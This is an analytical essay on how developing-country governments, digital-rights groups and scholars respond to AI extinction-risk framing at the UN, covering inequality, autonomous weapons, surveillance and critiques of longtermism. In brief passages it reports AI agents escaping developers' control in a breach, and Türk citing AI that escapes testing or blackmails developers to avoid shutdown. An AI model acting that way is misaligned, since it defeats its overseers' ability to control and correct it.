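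Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the Council in 2025 that Africa had suffered "in the wake of every critical invention". His examples were the technology that helped to enslave Africans and the gunpowder that "decimated" them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He called the subject "quite visceral" for Africans. He wanted global rules to limit the consequences of a few countries and companies holding such power over the rest of the world.

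In the cases Kabba named, people with a powerful new technology used it against people without it, and he infers that Africans have grounds to expect the same of AI. The guns did what their owners wanted, so solving the alignment problem would do nothing for the people AI is used against. This is the best reason for treating inequality as a danger in its own right, rather than as something to address once AI is safe. It also brings Kabba close to Bengio, who had listed the concentration of power among his three main risks at the same meeting. But the history is little help in judging the risk of losing control of AI, because gunpowder never acted against its owners' wishes.

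A government that calls inequality the main danger of AI has to compare it with the other dangers. Inequality is certain and millions of people already live with it, while extinction is uncertain but would be incomparably worse. None of these ministers made that comparison, and a foreign minister has little reason to in a ten-minute speech. They did give a reason to count inequality among the dangers.

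### Weapons already in use

In September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that during his country's recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions, along with fast cruise missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, against another. He was describing an adversary's conduct, so his account needs independent support. He also made a broader argument that does not depend on that account. He said that AI makes wars politically and operationally easier to start and shortens the time for decisions, which leaves less room for diplomacy.

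The danger comes from combining those two effects. Suppose a missile takes a few minutes to arrive, the target country cannot tell what kind of warhead it carries, and a computer recommends striking back within one minute. The country's leader may lose the chance to respond by waiting to check whether the computer is wrong, or may start a nuclear war over a mistake by acting immediately.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, were also a major concern for developing countries at the first meeting. Ecuador rejected the arming of AI and called for a binding international framework that would prohibit weapons over which people could not keep sufficient control. Brazil wanted "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons and gave what it called "a very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, citing reports that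 AI systems could design new poisonous compounds within hours. Ghana's representative compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones, because states would build them for an advantage and their rivals would then build their own to cancel it. He added that terrorist groups in Africa might already be experimenting with AI and drones.

In 2025, Aidarous al-Zubaidi of Yemen's government made a point similar to Ghana's last one. He said that the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of the country, had used certain technology to attack ships, and warned that if AI reached terrorists, it might lead to an escalation that nobody could control. Yemen is already at war, and his warning about misuse was much like Amodei's.

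None of these speakers said that future machines do not matter, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they chose to talk about. Pakistan's example also fits poorly with a simple contrast between present and future risks. A nuclear exchange would be a catastrophe, and some people think it could be existential. The scenario Asif described requires only people making decisions in a hurry and the kind of software that armies already own, so someone sceptical about superintelligence could accept every step of it.

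Frontier AI and autonomous weapons both raise problems of human control, but they call for separate rules and experts. Bengio's licences for frontier AI would probably do nothing about a cheap drone with a simple targeting program. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved no weapons. A small country's mission in New York may have one diplomat to cover both problems, and that diplomat can reasonably start with the weapons that are already killing people.

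### Whether AI belongs in the Security Council

Brazil made the fullest case against concentrating the discussion in the Security Council, at the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. Its representative said that AI, unlike other inventions with consequences for security, had developed mostly as a civilian technology, and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He therefore thought it premature to view AI mainly as a matter of peace and security. He said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents but should not "overly securitize the topic by concentrating discussions in this Chamber", and that the General Assembly was the best forum for a structured, long-term discussion.

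To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, usually chosen by a small group. A development official who sees that a university in Accra lacks advanced computer chips would try to provide money or cheaper access. A security official, worried that a terrorist or a rival state might misuse the same chips, would restrict who can buy them. Both may be right about the chips, but the restrictions would make it even harder for the university to get them.

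Treating AI as a security issue also changes who attends the meetings. Asharq Al-Awsat quoted Amodei as advising that the risks are "not only" for economic and technology ministries. If governments followed that advice, diplomats and defence officials would gain influence at the expense of those ministries, which handle AI in many developing countries. Brazil had warned of something similar.

Ghana said that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider UN membership had an equal stake in the outcome. Only 15 of the 193 member states vote on a Council resolution, and their votes are unequal because a single permanent member could veto binding rules on AI even if the other 14 members wanted them.

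African governments have complained about this arrangement for decades, and they want at least two permanent seats. Africa has three of the Security Council's ten elected seats. Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that five nations hold "a permanent power that the other 188 do not". Ethiopia's president, Taye Atske Selassie, asked how anyone could justify denying 1.6 billion Africans equal representation. The Los Angeles Times linked these speeches mainly to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The complaints are relevant to AI because the Council's voting rules apply to any subject it takes up.

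The Council can reduce the inequality by letting other states speak. Its September 2025 debate was open to non-members, and on the third day Türkiye's deputy foreign minister called it "truly a historic and visionary initiative", according to the United Nations' transcript. But non-members could not vote on anything the Council might later decide.

Defenders of the Council's role cite the UN Charter, which lets the Council determine what counts as a threat to the peace. Miliband argued that the Council was founded to address "the greatest collective challenges of our time". At the same meeting, Bengio said that no single country could contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua. If AI agents from a laboratory in one country shut down hospitals in another, it would be hard to argue that the matter fell outside the Council's remit.

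The Council has also interpreted its powers broadly before. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI and biological weapons would be legally possible and close to the narrow ban that Amodei wanted. But resolution 1540 shows why a government might share Ghana's concern, because 15 governments imposed legal duties on all the others.

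Some developing countries have welcomed the Council's involvement. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that the United Arab Emirates and Albania organised an informal meeting of Council members on AI in December 2023. A year later, Mozambique's foreign minister told the Council that it had "a crucial role" in making AI a force for peace. Her government had said in 2023 that unequal access to data, computing power and electricity could make AI a source of conflict. If so, inequality is partly a matter for the Council, and development and security questions are harder to separate than Brazil suggested.

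In 2023 Switzerland, then an elected member of the Council, proposed that the Council monitor the threats AI poses to peace and take guidance from the General Assembly's work on the legal framework. Most of these governments could probably accept that arrangement, and the Council seems to be moving toward it. Latvia holds the Council's presidency for November 2026, and its ambassador said that the Council does not intend to establish global rules for AI and that this task remains with the Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia and Greece have also set up an informal expert group on emerging threats. Brazil and Ghana have therefore largely got what they asked for on who writes general rules, at least for now.

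Proposals to govern AI through the Security Council do not solve the problem of the veto. Suppose AI agents built by an American company disabled power stations in Ghana. The Council could meet the same day, but the United States could block any resolution ordering the company to stop, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. The General Assembly could condemn the company but could not compel it to stop. The Council could pass binding rules only if neither the United States nor China, which build most frontier AI, vetoed them. Countries without a veto would have to obey those rules even if they had not agreed to them.

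## What digital-rights organisations object to

Ministers who object to extinction-risk framing mostly want a share in decisions about AI, whereas digital-rights organisations want limits on what anyone, including those ministers, may do with it. This is because the organisations campaign against states as well as companies, on behalf of people such as a woman whom a police camera mistakes for a suspect. Even a country without a veto can complain in the General Assembly, but she has no such forum, especially if her own government bought the camera.

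### Two objections from 2024

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, submitted *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) when the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI asked for comments on its interim report of December 2023. AlgorithmWatch objected to the way the report set AI's opportunities against its risks, arguing that much of what people say about both is speculation. It wanted the UN to start from what AI does to people today.

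The interim report had suggested work on "yet unknowable harms". AlgorithmWatch thought that work should wait until governments had tackled existing problems, and it objected to what it called the report's "existential threat" rhetoric. It traced the rhetoric to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It said that technology firms and investors back that view with enormous sums.

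AlgorithmWatch gave two reasons for calling existential-risk rhetoric dangerous. The first was that it distracts from real problems. Officials have limited time and money, and if they spend them on an imagined catastrophe, they have less for problems such as a welfare office that wrongly cuts off payments. The second was that a person who thinks this way could justify harming people now for the sake of a greater good later. If preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else, harm to living people can seem acceptable. AlgorithmWatch called this "diametrically opposed to a human rights-based perspective".

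AlgorithmWatch offered no evidence that the distraction had happened. The only footnote in the passage, to a news article about billionaire-funded lobbying, concerns where the money comes from. Its plan to turn to larger risks "afterwards" could easily mean never, because discrimination and exploitative labour will not end on some date. AlgorithmWatch quoted Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had said that regulation should start from "the harms that people experience and will likely experience". It agreed with him about starting from harm but recommended concentrating on harm that already exists, while Türk's wording also covers likely future harm.

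The organisation was equally critical of optimistic claims about AI. It said that calling AI a game changer in the climate crisis "sounds absurd at best", since governments already know what to do about the climate and fail to do it. It also asked for binding rules, complaining that six of the seven functions the advisory body proposed for international institutions involved only observation, soft law or self-regulation.

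*Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* makes the same complaint more sharply. Access Now, an international organisation that defends the digital rights of people and communities at risk, published the article on 24 September 2024, two days after states adopted the Global Digital Compact. The article argues that exemptions, among other things, have weakened rights-based rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. The article also blames companies that lobbied for wide exemptions.

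Access Now also criticised effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It said that organisations close to the movement had multiplied in AI policy and that even the moderate ones take "a radically utilitarian approach", meaning they judge policies by the total good they produce. It considered this approach fundamentally at odds with human rights, and said it drew public attention to speculative risks while AI-powered surveillance and online abuse of women and children continued.

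In one sentence Access Now went further and referred to "science fiction risks that will never materialize", but nobody knows whether they will. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, agents escaped their developers' control. That was far less serious than extinction, but it would have sounded like science fiction to many people in 2024. Access Now did not need the prediction for its argument, because it holds that a policy that violates people's rights is wrong even if the danger is real.

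Access Now's main request to the UN was to define which uses of AI should be forbidden and take steps to prohibit them. *AI Action Summit*, an Access Now paper, quotes the General Assembly's earlier rejection of AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The Assembly had not named any such systems, so a government could vote for the text and then declare that its own cameras comply. Access Now's examples of uses to prohibit were biometric mass surveillance, which identifies people in public by their faces or other bodily features whether or not they are suspected of anything, and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

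### Why expected benefits do not excuse a violation

Both organisations rely on the principle that a state may not violate one person's rights because others would gain from it. Suppose a surveillance programme would send 1,000 innocent people to prison but lower the chance of human extinction by an estimated one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so someone who only adds up gains and losses would approve it. If they also counted a trillion people who might live in future, the expected gain would be a million lives, and they would approve of jailing far more than 1,000 people.

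On the rights view, her mistake is to weigh the imprisonment of the 1,000 people against the benefit to others at all. They have a claim not to be imprisoned for other people's benefit, and a larger benefit does not weaken it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a later AlgorithmWatch paper by Müller and Spielkamp, uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for rights of this kind, "side-constraints". A side-constraint limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, and is not itself a goal to be weighed against others.

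Human rights law follows this principle strictly for a few rights. No benefit can justify torture or slavery. Most other rights, including privacy, have limits. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so a court has to ask whether a measure serves a legitimate purpose and whether a milder one would do, and then weigh the intrusion against what the measure achieves.

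AlgorithmWatch says early in its 2024 response that benefits such as efficiency cannot simply outweigh infringements of human rights, but later says that an AI system's benefit must outweigh its harm to fundamental rights. It doesn't quite reconcile the two positions. They are compatible if weighing is allowed only inside the legal test, where the state has to prove its case with evidence about a particular measure. A one-in-a-million reduction in a risk that nobody can measure would fail that test, and so would most claims about efficiency.

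These organisations apply the principle too broadly. It forbids certain acts, but it does not determine how governments should divide a research budget. A foundation that funds work on loss of control and none on discrimination has not violated anybody's rights. The principle therefore supports AlgorithmWatch's second complaint, about legitimising harm, but not its first, about distraction. Even the second was hypothetical, since AlgorithmWatch said only that one "could" legitimise harm this way and named nobody who had. Bengio's licences and compulsory insurance would burden companies without infringing anyone's basic rights. The second complaint would apply much better to a proposal to monitor what everyone does on their own computers in case somebody builds a dangerous system.

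### The right to life

People who worry about catastrophe can also appeal to human rights law, because it protects people from being killed. Ashwini K.P., the UN's special rapporteur on racism and an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, reminded states in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024) that Article 6 of the Covenant obliges them to protect life by law. She was writing about police use of AI rather than extinction, but the article is not limited to the police. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that the duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. It added that states must keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups.

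It follows that a government would violate the right to life if it could foresee that an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, had reasonable means of preventing it, and did nothing. The same would hold for a system that might escape control and kill people. On this argument, a catastrophe is a human rights matter before it happens, so rights organisations have no reason to leave it to others.

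Türk, whom AlgorithmWatch had quoted as an ally in 2024, now partly agrees with those who warn of existential risk. UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025) reported that in November 2025 he was warning about the power of technology companies and the misuse of generative AI. In *HRC63* (2026), his address to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, he said he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI may become "an existential risk to humanity". He presented this as one of several unfamiliar threats to people's rights. He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

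Türk asked countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. *UN* (Raja, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, a Malaysian organisation that campaigns on development, quotes his demand for "cast-iron guarantees" about the safety of AI "before it is too late". Türk also raised the older concerns, complaining in the same passage that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI. Elsewhere in the speech, he named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia as countries where digital surveillance is becoming a stronger tool of repression.

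Türk's speech lasted half an hour and was mostly about war, poverty, discrimination and repression. The passage on existential risk took perhaps a minute, but it supplied the headlines for Raja, Katanich (2026) (*UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*) and Farge (*UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*). Three headlines are a tiny sample, and other reporters may have led with the wars, but they show why campaigners against surveillance dislike having their concerns raised in the same speech as extinction. Farge also reported that when Türk's office said companies should reduce risks, it meant risks including disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, which are much milder than human extinction.

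The scope of the right to life depends on what counts as foreseeable. Misuse of AI by someone who wants a biological weapon is easy to foresee in outline, because people have tried to make such weapons before. Human extinction through loss of control is harder to call foreseeable, since it requires a series of events that have never occurred. Türk cited no article of any treaty, and two alarming kinds of behaviour do not show that the rest of the series would follow. Still, the law does not require certainty, and each new incident makes it harder for a government to claim that it had no warning.

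The right to life also has the limits that AlgorithmWatch cares about. A state must protect life by lawful means, so the duty could support licensing AI laboratories but could not justify torture or imprisoning 1,000 innocent people. States owe this duty to people rather than to the human species, so it gives governments a reason to prevent the deaths of the eight billion people now alive but does not oblige them to count a trillion possible descendants.

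People in poorer countries face a further difficulty, because the states that could regulate the leading companies may not accept that they owe this duty to foreigners. The United States has long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory, so a Ghanaian who feared an American AI system would have trouble using Article 6 against the US government.

### What UN experts have documented

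Nobody has to argue about foreseeability where the harm has already occurred. Ashwini K.P.'s report describes four ways in which AI produces racial discrimination.

A system trained on past cases that leave people out or reflect old prejudice will produce results with the same flaws. A survey of 21 public collections of skin images found that very few of their more than 100,000 pictures showed darker skin, so software trained on them may miss skin cancer in patients with darker skin. Bad design can also cause harm, even when the data are good. In the United States, a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a caesarean lowered the figure if she was Black or Hispanic, which may have led doctors to perform caesareans that those women did not need.

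Some governments discriminate on purpose. Ashwini K.P. cites reports that the Israeli army identifies and categorises people across the West Bank using face-recognition cameras in Hebron and a database of Palestinians, most of whom never consented to be in it. Finally, victims often can't find out why a system decided against them. A person who suspects an official of prejudice can ask a court to examine the official's reasons, but software may leave no comparable record, and the company that owns it may refuse to disclose how it works.

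Predictive policing shows how these faults can reinforce themselves. Police record more crime in neighbourhoods they have long patrolled heavily. Software that learns from those records sends more officers to the same streets, where they record more offences and skew the next forecast further, even if crime has not risen. In Uruguay, researchers found that location could stand in for ethnicity or social class in such software, so removing race from the data would not remove the bias.

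Much of her evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and some of it comes from press reports or campaigners' submissions, which she marks "reportedly". She warned that the concentration on the global North could leave gaps in what people know about minorities in the South. The evidence is enough to establish that AI already contributes to discrimination in policing, schools and medicine, but not how many people are affected worldwide.

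Ashwini K.P. also regretted that the advisory body's interim report made no specific reference to racial bias and discrimination. AlgorithmWatch had criticised the same report for its existential rhetoric. Together, the complaints look like a small case of misplaced attention at the UN, although she did not link the omission to that rhetoric, and the body's final report did list bias among its risks. At the end of 2024, a United Nations working group on people of African descent concluded that public and private regulators systematically overlook the racism in AI systems.

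In a report of 18 June 2026, the UN human rights office set out what states must do about AI under existing law. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants governments to check AI systems for as long as they use them, because some harms build up gradually and fall on groups rather than individuals. A welfare program that makes a small error against one district every month is an example. The office singled out welfare, policing, border control and the military. It also drew attention to contracts, because governments often buy AI from private companies under procurement rules that contain no binding rights requirements. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* also lists the automated denial of public services among the harms the office named.

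The UN human rights office's remedies include public registers of the systems governments use, independent audits and a right to challenge automated decisions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* notes that the office also wants states to apply the precautionary principle, under which lack of full proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. In the office's view, a state should not use a system if it cannot reduce the risk enough. This position is close to Access Now's demand for prohibitions, and to Bengio's demand, for extreme risks, that developers first show a model is safe.

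### Facial recognition in Brazil

Brazil is one of the few developing countries whose experience Ashwini K.P. describes. Faulty facial recognition has reportedly led police there to falsely accuse and arrest people. She cites a 2019 study that found that 90% of people arrested in Brazilian cities on the basis of the technology were of African descent. A group of Brazilian experts sent her the figure.

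A police camera of this kind photographs faces in a street or station. Software turns each face into a set of measurements and compares them with those of wanted people. If two sets are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who may stop the person. Somebody has to decide how similar they must be. With a more lenient setting, police catch more suspects but also stop more innocent people.

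Even a very good face-recognition system can produce mostly false alerts, because wanted people are rare. Suppose cameras at a carnival scan a million faces, including those of 100 people with warrants against them, and the software finds all 100 but wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the rest. The police will receive about 1,100 alerts, of which about 1,000 concern innocent people. An officer who hears that the software is right 99.9% of the time may trust an alert that has only a one-in-eleven chance of being correct.

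Ashwini K.P., citing Amnesty International, writes that the system used by the Delhi police was accurate in only 2% of cases and put minorities at greater risk of false arrest. Accuracy that low is a poor basis for an arrest however it is measured, but she doesn't explain what counted as a case, and the figure would mean something different for searches than for alerts.

The Brazilian figure alone does not prove that the software is biased. About 56% of Brazilians described themselves as Black or brown in the 2022 census, so 90% is far above their share of the population, but there are at least three possible explanations. The software may misidentify dark-skinned people more often, as studies of commercial systems elsewhere have found. The list of wanted people may already contain too many Black Brazilians because of past policing. Or the police may put the cameras where Black people live.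 To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many of the arrests were mistaken, and for whom, which the 90% figure does not show.

The explanations call for different remedies. Better training images would help with the first but not the other two, and might make things worse, since an accurate system would let the police carry out unequal policing more efficiently. This is why Access Now wants a ban on biometric mass surveillance rather than a standard for its accuracy. Its case is weaker against narrower uses, such as searching for one missing child in recorded video, where the police do not have to identify everyone who walks past.

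Schools in Brazil also use facial recognition for attendance and security. According to a submission to Ashwini K.P., neither the municipalities nor the states studied its effect on human rights or the risk of discrimination before installing it. When she wrote, Brazil's legislature was considering a bill to regulate AI, but she had heard that people of African descent had little effective say in it. A year earlier, Brazil's diplomats had told the Security Council that people must keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons, a position the government can hold sincerely even while its own police defer to facial recognition.

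### How AlgorithmWatch changed its position

In its 2024 response, AlgorithmWatch asked for existing problems to be dealt with first. Müller and Spielkamp no longer ask for this in their paper, written in 2025 or later. They say the organisation takes both long-term and current risks seriously, and they consider companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers justified. They aim to address harm "today and tomorrow" while building guardrails for an uncertain future.

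Digital-rights organisations object to a debate in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, gets most of the attention. They think people who discuss AGI tend to assume that it will arrive and that all other policy must fit around it. In their view, this leaves citizens to ask how to align such a system with human values, and no longer whether they want companies to build it, or on what terms. The criticism is fair of some company heads, but it does not apply to Bengio, whose proposed licences would let a government refuse permission to build such a system.

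Müller and Spielkamp also argue that human rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe, by weakening democracies and leaving states unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, though they admit that it needs empirical research. They object to others' probabilities for resting on personal judgement, yet they give no method for their own judgement of likelihood. Their argument holds without the comparison, because a person who fears extinction has some reason to care about surveillance however likely each path is.

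Their evidence that companies neglect present harms is thin. It is an informal look at the jobs Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising in late August 2025, which seemed to involve more research on speculative scenarios than on effects on society. Vacancies on one date don't show how many people already do each kind of work.

Müller and Spielkamp still think the two camps could learn from each other. They see the obstacle as a method of reasoning in which extinction always outweighs other concerns because the numbers attached to it are so large, and so one side is "designed to override the other". If advocates of extinction-risk policy gave up that method and accepted rights as limits, little in the paper would rule out cooperation.

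Other rights organisations took a softer line. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, by the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, asked governments to prioritise "AI safety, grounded in human rights". ARTICLE 19 was trying to persuade governments that safety would help the industry rather than hold it back, an argument that AlgorithmWatch and Access Now had little interest in making.

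### Trade, data and corporate power

A United Nations expert found in 2024 that technology companies engage more with civil society in the global North than in the South, and that Southern groups have limited access to the networks that deal with AI and human rights. Some Southern groups also want to discuss other issues.

An essay in Bot Populi by people close to the Indian organisation IT for Change sets out their position during the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. It criticises a view of human rights that stops at privacy and individual freedom, because that view leaves out the economy in which companies make AI, which privacy protections alone would not change. Workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico label data and moderate content for large companies in near-sweatshop conditions. Trade rules can prevent governments from inspecting a program's source code,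 and patents keep the profits with the firms that hold them.

One of the essay's examples is Meta's announcement of an AI translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. The model performed poorly in several, including Amharic and two dialects of Twi, and the local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in those languages. Meta's announcement nevertheless drove investment away from local businesses. Nobody's rights had been violated in the usual sense, and an audit for discrimination might have recommended only that Meta improve the model's Amharic translations. The essay proposes public funding for computing infrastructure in the South, possibly including a research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

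According to the essay, poor countries were losing out under market rules well before company heads began to warn of catastrophe. Its complaints include neither extinction nor distraction by talk of it. If the essay is right, ending those warnings would do little for those countries. The groups would still share one of Bengio's three fears, the concentration of power, and would probably distrust strict licences if only the largest firms could afford to qualify.

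These groups also have a more favourable view of the state than many privacy campaigners do. In 2024 some internet pioneers warned the UN that the Compact might centralise control of the internet in governments' hands. The Global Digital Justice Forum, which speaks for Southern movements and organisations, called this alarmist. It said that large companies had already captured the internet and that people need governments to provide public digital services as well as prevent abuse. But a ministry that can build a national data centre can also use it to store records of citizens' movements. The Forum's answer requires courts and regulators that can restrain the ministry, and several of the governments it would empower do not have them.

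The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of organisations that works on internet access and rights, falls between the two camps. APC wants regulators to presume that algorithms are biased, which would help people who challenge a decision, and to ban systems whose risks to human rights cannot be reduced. It also objected that the Compact treats technology giants as equals of states. But it opposed a new fund for AI in developing countries because "the real priority is establishing baseline digital equality". A national AI model is of little use to a village without affordable internet. Bot Populi's essay argues for public investment in the kind of infrastructure that such a fund might have paid for, so even Southern campaigners who agree about corporate power disagree about what to fund first.

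### The disagreement with Southern governments

In a 2024 article, Access Now criticises effective altruists, then says that the "understandable desire" to distribute AI's benefits evenly also draws attention away from harms, a claim many developing-country ministers would dislike. International debate focuses more on computing power, data and training than on how police forces use AI systems.

Algeria, Gabon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo came to the Security Council to talk about those subjects. For a minister whose country has almost no data centres, access to AI is a matter of justice, and a Northern campaigner who calls it a distraction may sound like someone who already has it. The minister can equally say that conferences on facial recognition distract from the lack of electricity. Attention is limited, so the same objection applies to every cause, not only to the risk of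 extinction.

The law can provide both access to AI and protection from it. Ashwini K.P. recommended in a single list that states consider prohibiting systems with unacceptable risks to human rights, and that they cooperate so that countries share AI's benefits more fairly. Access Now has since moved in that direction. In *Oral Statement Inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Giandana Gigena (2026) told delegates in Geneva on its behalf that countries of the "Global Majority", a term some campaigners prefer to Global South, should be able to build their own technical capacity. He also asked for binding rules on surveillance and a halt to AI tools that help armies break international law. He said people need access to AI, but above all they need "agency". He did not mention existential risk.

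Governments and campaigners still disagree about surveillance. Access Now reports that authorities in Buenos Aires, Brasília and Uruguay want to give facial recognition for public security a legal basis, and it has urged local groups to resist. In 2025, a group of mostly European states, joined by Brazil, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay, sponsored a draft resolution on digital technologies at the UN Human Rights Council. The Council adopted it without a vote, which suggests that governments had little objection to its general language. A resolution instructing police forces to stop using live facial recognition would be harder for governments to accept, and several of those that want a larger say in AI rules might vote against it.

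## Scholars' arguments about colonial history, longtermism and whose survival counts

Few of the AI uses that digital-rights groups want to ban would count as existential risks under the usual definition, because humanity could survive and later correct them. Some scholars think the definition itself is flawed. Others criticize the philosophy that made existential risk an academic subject, or ask why so few people get to decide what counts as a danger to everyone.

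### Existential for whom?

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, Singh and Vale argue that AI already creates existential hazards for people in the South. They wrote before ChatGPT, when the standard example of existential risk from AI was a superintelligence that seized the world's resources to make paperclips.

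Singh and Vale's first premise, taken from disaster research, is that the damage a hazard does depends on the hazard itself, how many people it reaches and how well they can withstand it. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later a far stronger one, of magnitude 8.8, killed about 500 in Chile. Their second premise is that populations in the South are less protected, partly because of colonial history, and that the way the North develops AI makes this worse. They conclude that these populations face, now or soon, harms as great and as morally significant as those a hostile superintelligence would cause.

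Their first example is autonomous weapons, which they say are used mostly by Northern states against people in the South. They name Israel and the United States, and cite UN experts who reported in 2021 that weapons able to find their own targets had attacked retreating forces in Libya. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the civilian deaths they mention come from a 2012 study of American drones, which people flew by remote control. In Libya, the UN experts named a weapon from a Turkish manufacturer and did not say whether it had killed anyone.

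A stronger case has since appeared in Gaza. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by a group of human rights advocates in the American law and policy forum Just Security, noted that Israel was reportedly using AI to identify targets there and said this had contributed to the pace of killing. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide in Gaza before the International Court of Justice, and Israel denies the accusation.

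Singh and Vale's economic example is call centres in places like the Philippines, where they expected chatbots to take so many jobs that people's survival would be at stake. Philippine outsourcing firms employed more people in 2024 than in 2021, but chatbots have improved a great deal and the prediction may still come true. Singh and Vale also point to the mining that supplies AI hardware and to electronic waste from rich countries, which do the most damage where environmental agencies have little money.

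Even if all this evidence were solid, it would not show a threat to humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope (one person, a group or all of humanity) and by intensity (whether the victims can recover). He called a risk existential only if it was both global and "terminal", so that it would destroy humanity or cripple it for good. A worldwide recession does not qualify, because people recover from it. Genocide that annihilates a people is a "local terminal risk", and so is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for the cities it would hit. The war that Pakistan's defence minister feared is therefore not an existential risk by Bostrom's definition.

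Under this scheme, AI weapons could at worst be a local terminal risk, and people can recover from losing a call-centre job. Singh and Vale call both existential, which changes the question from whether humanity survives to whether particular populations do.

The new subject is still worth discussing, as long as speakers make clear whose existence is at stake. The destruction of a people is as complete for its members as the destruction of the species would be. Small island states have long called climate change existential in this sense, and other delegations understand them. Bostrom's language also helps explain the objection. He wrote that for humankind as a whole even the world wars and AIDS were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected, and meant only that they had not settled the long-term fate of the species.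 But a reader in Namibia, where German colonial troops killed most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908, may fairly ask why anyone would judge such events by their effect on the species' long-term fate.

Singh and Vale also make a better argument that keeps the standard definition. In later work, Bostrom counted "flawed realization" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity reaches the height of its technological powers, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that a future with no hostile superintelligence, or even with a benevolent one, would qualify if reaching it caused ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations.

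It is fair to widen the concept in this way, because its definition has always covered futures in which people survive but live far worse than they could have. But it is hard to show that the misery would be permanent. Extreme poverty has become less common across most of the South since 1990, so present misery can be remedied. However, owners of very capable AI might be able to make their advantage permanent if they no longer needed anyone else's labour or consent. Some researchers think a catastrophe could happen gradually in roughly this way.

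### Eugenics and the arithmetic of future people

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published the best-known attack on longtermism in 2024. They call their target TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four expect or want technology to transform humanity, for example by enhancing people's bodies, settling space or creating a superhuman intelligence. Rationalists try to improve people's reasoning and decisions, and many worry about AI.

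Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. In their paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind the goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, a movement that tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build AGI. In their view, this movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its leaders talk about safety to avoid accountability.

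A separate premise of the paper is that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are "undefined". Jaiswal (2025) puts this premise near the beginning of her summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list all the uses of a machine that is supposed to do everything. This premise does not depend on eugenics, and it fits well with Bengio's proposed licences.

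The historical claim has some support. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity could lose its potential. The worry is that less intelligent people will have more children, although Bostrom thought other developments would make these pressures irrelevant.

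But Huxley was also the first director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which does not make UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics wrong. Similarly, the origin of the idea that developers could lose control of advanced AI does not settle whether it is true.

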